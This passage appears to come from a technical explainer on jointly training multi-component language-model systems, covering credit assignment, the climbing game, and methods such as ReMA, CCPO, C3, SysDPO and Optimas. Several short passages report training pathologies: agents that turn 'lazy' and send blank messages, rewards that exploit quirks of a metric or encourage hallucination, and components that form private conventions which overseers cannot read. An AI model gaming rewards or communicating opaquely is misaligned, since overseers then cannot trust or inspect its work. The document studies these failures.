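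| Manager and worker (HIRO) | No | The manager can set a new goal | No, they fit one body and a few tasks |
| Self-driving system | Not in traditional chains, but yes in end-to-end training | The planner reacts to traffic, but components can't renegotiate their roles | Limited to driving, though some start from general models |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | The router chooses experts for each token | The whole model may be, but a single expert is not |

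Compound language-model systems have a disadvantage in the second column and an advantage in the next two. A developer can't easily determine which of a language model's weights caused a bad result, but can instruct the model to number passages from 1. A frozen vision encoder can't follow such an instruction. Language models can also ask each other for missing facts, although the experiments on split information showed that they often don't.

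### When independent design is safe

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a general account of systems that people can understand one component at a time. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its components are strong and interactions between them are weak. Each component of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through their overall effect.

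One of Simon's examples is heat in a building. Air mixes quickly within a room, while heat passes slowly through the walls. An engineer can therefore study how one room warms up over a few minutes without knowing what is happening next door. Over a day, the neighboring room matters, but the engineer needs only its average temperature and can ignore details such as the draft under its window.

Simon was describing how systems behave, but the idea also helps to show when separate training is safe. In this invented example, two components have adjustable settings x and y. Each component's own test is best when its setting is 0, but the system also works better when the two settings add up to 1:

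system's loss = x² + y² + k(x + y − 1)²

The number k measures how strongly the components are coupled. Separate training sets both x and y to 0, for a loss of k. Joint training sets both to k/(1 + 2k), for a loss of k/(1 + 2k). The difference is

cost of separate training = 2k² / (1 + 2k)

The penalty for separate training is about 0.017 when the coupling is weak (k = 0.1) and about 0.67, or 40 times as much, when k = 1. With weak coupling, a developer could reasonably accept such a small penalty in return for components that are easier to replace.

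The amount of information passed between components is a poor guide to how strongly they are coupled. Swapping a single pair of coordinates can ruin a shared map, while a long plan in ordinary prose may work equally well with many executors. For planners and executors, it is more useful to check whether the ranking of planners changes with the executor, as it did in the invented example earlier.

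Simon's distinction between fast and slow changes also applies. A manager can treat its worker as fixed if the worker changes much more slowly than the manager learns. HIRO's worker changed too quickly for this, so its manager needed relabeled records.

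## Training the components together

When two components depend on each other as closely as HIRO's manager and worker, a developer can try training them on the result of the whole system. The simplest way is to score each complete run and give every component that score as its reward. No local objective can then conflict with the system objective. But components that learn at the same time can settle on a poor combination of behaviors, and a single score for the whole run doesn't show how much each component contributed to it.

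### How two learners get stuck

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) describes the game now known as the climbing game. Two players each choose one of three actions without communicating, and both receive the payoff in the table. The averages are what each action earns against a partner who chooses at random.

| | Left | Center | Right | Row player's average |
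|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Middle | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Column player's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best result, 11, requires Top and Left, but early in training each of these actions loses 6.3 on average, because the partner often picks the action that gives both players −30. Bottom and Right look best, so the players start there and earn 5. The row player then finds that Middle earns 6 against Right, and the column player finds that Center earns 7 against Middle. They stop there, because a player who switches to Top or Left alone gets −30. Left would be the column player's best action only if the row player already chose Top more than 77% of the time and Middle the rest of the time.

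The players have the same reward, so their interests don't conflict. A single learner that controlled both actions could try all nine combinations and find the reward of 11. But ten components with three options each have 59,049 combinations, and a language model can write far more than three different messages.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) studied the problem of deciding whether two agents, each with its own partial view, can reach a given average score within a limited number of steps. They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Such an algorithm does exist for a single agent that sees everything.

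The proof is about finding the best possible policies in the worst case. It doesn't imply that a particular system is hard to improve, or that separate training would find better policies than joint training. If the agents can freely share everything they see, they face the easier problem of a single decision-maker.

### Lazy agents

Credit assignment means working out how much each component contributed to the system's result. A shared reward penalizes both the research assistant's planner and its writer when the planner writes good queries but the writer misreads the passages. It also rewards both if the writer answers correctly from memory after the planner's queries turn up nothing useful.

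Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied how a shared reward affects ReMA, a system for mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors progress, and another does the reasoning. Both are the same language model with different instructions. To measure a message's influence, they blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the probabilities for the next message changed.

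Before training, both agents influenced the conversation. After training, the planning agent did nearly all the work, and the reasoning agent often copied it or sent blank messages. The researchers call such an agent lazy. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the pair's score fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems, which is too small to show that training did harm. Averaged over seven test sets, the trained pair scored 52.0%, slightly above the untrained pair's 50.2% but below the 55.1% of the same model trained to work alone.

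Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the run. Suppose two successful runs are identical until the reasoning agent's first reply, but one lasts two turns and the other lasts four. The reply in the shorter run gets a weight of 1/2, and the reply in the longer run gets 1/4. Blank or repetitive replies tended to occur in shorter runs, so training reinforced them more strongly.

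The paper also argues that the formula favors short runs when both runs fail, but it seems to favor long ones, because a larger weight on a negative reward is a larger penalty. Still, the division seems to matter in practice. The researchers removed it, added a reward for messages that influenced the next one, and taught the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work when that would help. The average rose to 58.4%. Restoring the division alone lowered the score on olympiad problems from 52.3% to 47.9%, and dropping the influence reward lowered it to 45.3%.

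Influence is an imperfect measure of credit, though. A misleading message can influence the next one as much as a helpful one.

### Removing an agent or replacing its message

A more direct approach is to ask how the result would change without the agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply this idea to a thinker that writes notes and a solver that writes the answer. Their method, CCPO, defines an agent's credit as

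score of the team − score of the team without that agent

The thinker's credit is 1 if the solver gets a problem right only with the notes, 0 if the solver is right either way, and −1 if the notes turn a right answer into a wrong one. Removing the solver would leave no answer, so the solver's reward combines the team's score with the score it gets alone.

The table compares CCPO with a shared reward. Both versions used GRPO.

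| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small, between 1.0 and 2.2 points. The changes on AMC23 are larger but include both gains and losses, and that set has only 40 problems, so a 12.5-point change is a difference of five problems. With a different training algorithm, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored lower on MATH500 with CCPO (84.4%) than with a shared reward (87.0%). Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solver's solo attempts.

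The thinker also contributed little. Removing it from the trained teams lowered their MATH500 scores by only 1.4 to 4.6 points, so better credit assignment had little to improve.

Chen, Sun and colleagues point out in *The Trace Is the State* (2026) that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, while training requires knowing which of its possible messages is best. Their method, C3, keeps the run up to a given message, replaces that message with several alternatives, and finishes the run a few times from each. A message's credit is its average score minus the average for the other alternatives. Suppose four alternative messages lead to success in 75%, 25%, 50% and 50% of reruns. The credit of the best message is 0.75 − 0.42 = 0.33, and that of the worst is 0.25 − 0.58 = −0.33.

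C3's rankings from four reruns per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 reruns. The correlation between rankings from two separate sets of 16 reruns was only slightly higher, at 0.73. A model trained on the same data to predict the scores had a correlation of 0.29. C3 beat a method with a shared reward by 8.28 points on MATH500, averaged over five training runs.

C3 only works if the developer can restart the system from the middle of a run. That is easy when agents exchange only text, and much harder when an agent has already sent an email or changed a database. C3 also needs more reruns as the number of messages grows. Eight reruns per question are too few to compare even two alternatives for each of five messages.

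### SysDPO: preferences over complete runs

Preference training is another way to use the system's result. SysDPO, which Wang and colleagues used on picture series like the angry cats, extends direct preference optimization from one model to a whole system.

The system generates four series for each request, and the developer keeps both the captions and the pictures. A program ranks the series by how steadily the attribute rises. Each pair of series gives one comparison, so each request gives six.

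The system's graph then shows how to calculate the probability of a complete run. The language model writes the captions from the request, and the image model draws each picture from its own caption, so

p(run) = p(captions | request) × p(picture 1 | caption 1) × p(picture 2 | caption 2) × p(picture 3 | caption 3)

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which each term involves only one model. Each model can therefore learn from its own term, and no gradient has to pass through the text of the captions. Training minimizes

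loss = −log σ(β × [g(better run) − g(worse run)])

Here g is the logarithm of a run's current probability divided by its probability before training, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made the better run twice as likely and the worse run half as likely. Then g is 0.69 for the better run and −0.69 for the worse one, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.41. (Image generators of this kind don't provide exact probabilities, so Wang and colleagues minimize an upper bound on the loss.)

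| Version | Series in the right order | Average series score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 32% | −0.20 |
| Best of four series, no training | 67% | 0.16 |
| Only the image model trained | 38% | −0.03 |
| Only the language model trained | 65% | 0.23 |
| Both trained | 73% | 0.25 |

Training only the language model gained 33 points, compared with 41 for training both models. A developer who can't change the image model would therefore still get most of the improvement, at least on this task.

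SysDPO can also use ordinary preference data, which contains only requests and final answers. Wang and colleagues used such data to train their drafting and revising models. Because the data has no drafts, the method samples a few likely ones and adds up the probability of reaching the answer through each. The pair beat its untrained version in 60.4% of comparisons when only the drafting model was trained, and in 63.9% when only the revising model was trained. Both results lie between the 57.3% for separate training and the 66.4% for joint training given earlier. The test had only 193 requests, so differences of a few points could be chance.

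The loss in SysDPO raises the probability of everything in the better run, including any poor caption that the image model happened to compensate for, so it does not solve credit assignment. As with a shared reward, only averaging over many comparisons separates the useful choices from the rest.

### Optimas: local rewards that track the system

Optimas instead gives each component its own reward and tries to keep that reward in line with the system's score. Wu and colleagues repeat the following steps, choosing a component at random each time:

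1. Run the system as far as the chosen component and sample two different outputs from it.
2. Finish the run from each output, several times if the later steps are random, and label the output with the higher average score as the better one.
3. Train a reward model on many such comparisons, so that it learns to predict which outputs lead to good results.
4. Improve the component against this reward, using reinforcement learning for weights, a search over wordings for a prompt, or sampling for a choice between models.
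5. Keep the change only if the whole system does better on a small validation set, and then update the reward models.

The last step is necessary because changing one component changes the inputs to later components and the effects of earlier components' outputs. A reward model trained on the old system may score the new system's outputs inaccurately.

The table compares Optimas with DSPy, a tool that searches for better prompts. A higher score is better on every task, though the measures differ.

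| Task | One model | System before tuning | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Product recommendation | 20.2 | 21.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 54.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 0.0 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions that link several facts | 21.6 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Programming | 35.5 | 36.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report that Optimas improves on the best competing method by an average of 11.92%. For two tasks, their calculation does not use the strongest alternative, which for programming was the unchanged system. Using the strongest alternative for every task gives an average improvement of about 10.6%. Optimas needed about 710 runs of the whole system per task on average, slightly fewer than DSPy.

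The reward models ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time, from 65% on medical questions to 91% on programming. GPT-4o, judging from 20 examples, was right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Even a capable model evidently has difficulty judging how a component's output will affect the final result if it has not learned from that system's runs.

A learned reward can also pick up quirks of the system's score. On the questions that link several facts, one reward model learned to prefer short answers because F1, the word-overlap score, penalizes extra words. This is useful if the developer cares about F1, but less so if users want explanations.

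Under certain conditions, Optimas provably reaches a point where changing any single component would not help. The outcome with a payoff of 7 in the climbing game is such a point, so improving components one at a time can't guarantee an escape from the trap that two simultaneous learners fall into.

### Strong models that add little to a team

Many developers can train only one of the models in their system. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, first examined whether such developers can simply choose the model that scores best on its own. They define a model's compositional strength as how much it adds to a team, and estimate it by

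score of the full team − score of the team without that model

This estimate takes much less computation than the standard alternative, the Shapley value, which averages a model's contribution over every order in which the models could join the team. With eight models, the Shapley value requires scores for up to 256 teams, while leaving out one model at a time requires nine.

The researchers tested five pools of models, 12 collaboration methods and 12 sets of tasks. They grouped the methods into three families: routing each question to one model, letting models exchange text, and training models or a combining component for teamwork. In 12 of the 15 combinations of pool and family, a model's score on its own had no statistically significant relationship with its contribution to the team. In the other three, the correlation was at most 0.29.

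Ability may still matter. If two models can each solve every problem, removing either one doesn't hurt the team's results, so both get a compositional strength of zero. A strong model in a pool of strong models may therefore look useless only because it is replaceable. The pools also contained only three to eight models, often of similar ability, which makes a relationship between ability and compositional strength hard to detect. In the earlier tests of planners and coders, where the two models had different jobs, the same planner was usually best for every coder. Solo scores may be a poorer guide to a model's value in a team when all the models attempt the same job.

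### Training one model among frozen partners

Feng and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, specifically to help its team. The three larger models on the team stayed frozen. The team made several complete attempts at each question, and every message Qwen wrote received the score of the team's final answer in that attempt. The training updates used only the tokens that Qwen had written. AgentFlow's developers trained its planner in much the same way.

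Training Qwen to maximize its contribution seems to require running the partners without it, to find out what they would have scored. The mathematics makes this unnecessary. Let R₁ to R_K be the team's scores on K attempts at one question, and let b be the partners' average score without Qwen. Qwen's contribution in attempt *j* is Rⱼ − b. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which gives

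(Rⱼ − b) − average of (R − b) = Rⱼ − average of R

Subtracting the average removes b because b is the same for every attempt at the question. For example, suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 1 and 1, and b is 0.5. The contributions are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting that average from each contribution gives 0.25, −0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting the average of the original scores, 0.75, from each score gives the same four numbers.

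This also makes CCPO's gains harder to explain. CCPO samples a separate solo answer for each attempt, so the solo scores don't cancel exactly, but what they leave behind is noise unrelated to the thinker's notes. CCPO's advantage over a shared reward under GRPO therefore probably comes from something else, such as how Li and colleagues reshape the credit before training or the separate reward they give the solver.

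Feng and colleagues trained Qwen in three kinds of team on eight sets of tasks. On average, the teams' scores rose by 4.8 points when another model ranked and merged the answers, 4.0 when the models debated, and 5.4 when a selection method ran several models in parallel. The teams improved in all 24 settings and had the best score of all the methods tested in 21 of them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded Qwen for its own answers, also helped the team in most settings, though less than the new method did. In the debating teams, it came within 1.1 points of the new method on average. But it sometimes hurt the team. On a set of multilingual questions, one version raised Qwen's own score by 6.2 points but lowered the team's by 3.6.

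The skills also carried over to new situations. After training on one set of mathematics questions, Qwen raised its team's score on unfamiliar olympiad problems by 7.5 points, while the two versions trained on their own answers lowered it by 20 and 25 points. The benefit also held with two ways of working together that Qwen had never been trained on.

Qwen received the same reward for every message, much as the agents in ReMA did, but didn't become lazy in a way that hurt the team, possibly because its partners were frozen and couldn't learn to take over its work. Freezing the partners also keeps Qwen's inputs more stable, but it limits what training can achieve. In the climbing game, for example, a learner whose partner always plays Middle can score at most 7.

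### When prompt optimization is a coin flip

Changing prompts takes much less compute than changing weights, and several tools now do it automatically for whole systems. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two assumptions behind these tools: that optimizing prompts is worthwhile, and that different components' prompts depend on each other and so need to be tuned together.

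To test the first assumption, they applied six optimization methods to four tasks, with three repeats of each, using Claude Haiku. In 49% of these 72 runs, the optimized prompt scored lower than the original. The failure rate was higher with Amazon's Nova Lite model. On one task, though, all six methods raised the score, by up to 6.8 points. They found that optimization helped only when a task rewarded a form of output that the model could produce but didn't use by default.

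For the second, they tried many combinations of prompts in two-agent systems, with 18,000 evaluations across the study. They used analysis of variance to test whether the best prompt for one agent depended on the other agent's prompt, as in the earlier example of two planners and two executors. They found no significant interaction (all p-values were above 0.52). Any apparent interaction was no larger than random variation would produce.

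The two results come from different experiments. The 72 runs optimized prompts for single agents, so the 49% figure doesn't measure how often joint optimization of a whole system fails. Each run also used only 20 training questions, so a method could choose a prompt that suited those questions by luck.

Other studies have found larger effects, in both directions. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) tested two prompt optimizers on many teams of language models and found gains of up to 24.0 points and losses of up to 16.0. The optimizers worked best when each agent's job was explicit and easy to check, and when the agents communicated in a fixed structure. Larger teams were often harder to optimize. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), new prompts for the coordinating and researching roles raised the average reward by 0.079 on 500 tasks that the optimizer hadn't seen. The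 search for these prompts used only 24 validation tasks, so prompt optimization can sometimes work with a small set of examples.

### Do trained weights interact?

The components' weights may interact even though their prompts do not. A prompt mostly selects among things a model can already do, while training can create new abilities and habits. For instance, if training teaches two models a private code, each model's half of the code is useless without the other's.

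The SysDPO results allow a rough check. In the picture system, the interaction between training the two models was

73 − 65 − 38 + 32 = 2 points

so the gains from training each model simply added up. For the two language models, taking 50% as the untrained pair's score against itself, the interaction was

66.4 − 60.4 − 63.9 + 50 = −7.9 points

which means that the gains partly overlapped. Neither result suggests that the models needed to learn at the same time. Most of the benefit over separate training seems to have come from using preferences about the system's final output, which a developer can do one component at a time. The calculation for the language models is tentative, since the test was small and win rates don't add up exactly.

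However, these systems were loosely coupled. A better caption helps with almost any image model, and a better draft helps almost any reviser. In the climbing game, by contrast, moving from Middle and Center to Top and Left has an interaction of 11 + 30 + 30 + 7 = 78. Whether passages are numbered from 0 or 1 matters in a similar way, because changing the numbering in only one component can break a working pair, while changing it in both does no harm. A test of prompts would miss this coupling if all its prompts used the same numbering.

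Zhang and colleagues estimate that their test for interactions costs about $80, which is much less than joint training costs. A developer could run the test before joint training, as long as the versions tested differ in the formats and conventions the components must share.

### What joint training costs

Wang and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one high-end chip to train two language models with 1.8 billion parameters each. Larger systems need far more computation. Zhang's survey of this work, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 agents over 4,000 steps. If each attempt at a question took that many steps during training, eight attempts would take 32,000 steps and produce only eight scores. Each score would cover thousands of decisions, so it would give only a weak signal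 about any one of them. Most of the academic experiments in the survey use runs of 10 to 100 steps.

Such training is possible on a larger scale. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the coordinating model in the earlier Kimi K2.5, which directs up to 100 agents. The reward depended on the quality of the result, working in parallel and finishing subtasks. Moonshot has not published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the training.

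A jointly trained component can also depend on the system it was trained in. Zhang points out that a model moved to another harness receives different inputs and has different actions available, so it may behave like a different model. The private conventions of the Hanabi agents showed that dependence on particular partners can be severe. Qwen succeeded in unfamiliar kinds of team, which suggests that the dependence is milder when a capable language model learns among frozen partners that communicate in ordinary text.

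Components trained together are harder to replace because they depend on each other. When a provider withdraws one model, the developer may have to retrain the components that learned to work with it, and the comparisons or scores from the old system may no longer apply. A developer can limit this dependence by training with several different partners, which costs more, or by training only one component and leaving the rest unchanged.

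Joint training can also make a system harder to inspect. If only the final answer earns a reward, the components have no incentive to write messages that people can follow. For example, a developer who reads the blank messages in ReMA's log learns nothing about what that agent contributed. Rewarding clear messages might help, but it would also reintroduce a local objective that can conflict with the system's objective.

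### One model for every role

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training one model to plan, search, write and check. Sang and colleagues call this approach "model-native". In a pipeline, the developer's code determines when the model plans, searches or stops. A model-native agent makes these decisions itself, and reinforcement learning rewards it for the result of the whole task.

OpenAI's o1 learned to plan its reasoning in this way, and o3 also learned when to use tools. Some models now learn what to store in memory and when to look it up. Google's first research agent followed a hand-built sequence of steps, while OpenAI's agent learned its strategy for the whole investigation. Sang and colleagues say the learned approach works more consistently over long tasks and adapts better to unexpected information.

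A single model needs no private convention to follow its own plan, and it can use everything in its context. Upgrading it changes every role at once. In the ReMA experiments, a model trained to work alone did better than one trained in two roles with a shared reward. But the improved two-role version did better than both, so dividing the work can be worthwhile when the training suits it.

Training a single model still requires credit assignment, because a research agent may make hundreds of decisions before its report receives a score. Sang and colleagues warn that rewards based on this score may encourage hallucinations when a false claim happens to lead to a good score. Rewards are also hard to define for qualities such as insight, which have no single right answer.

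Some components have to stay separate because they have different owners, hold data that others may not read, or run on different devices. A separate checker can also catch mistakes that a model would miss in its own answer. Even a model-native research assistant would therefore have interfaces with its search engine and checker, though it would have learned to use them as they are.
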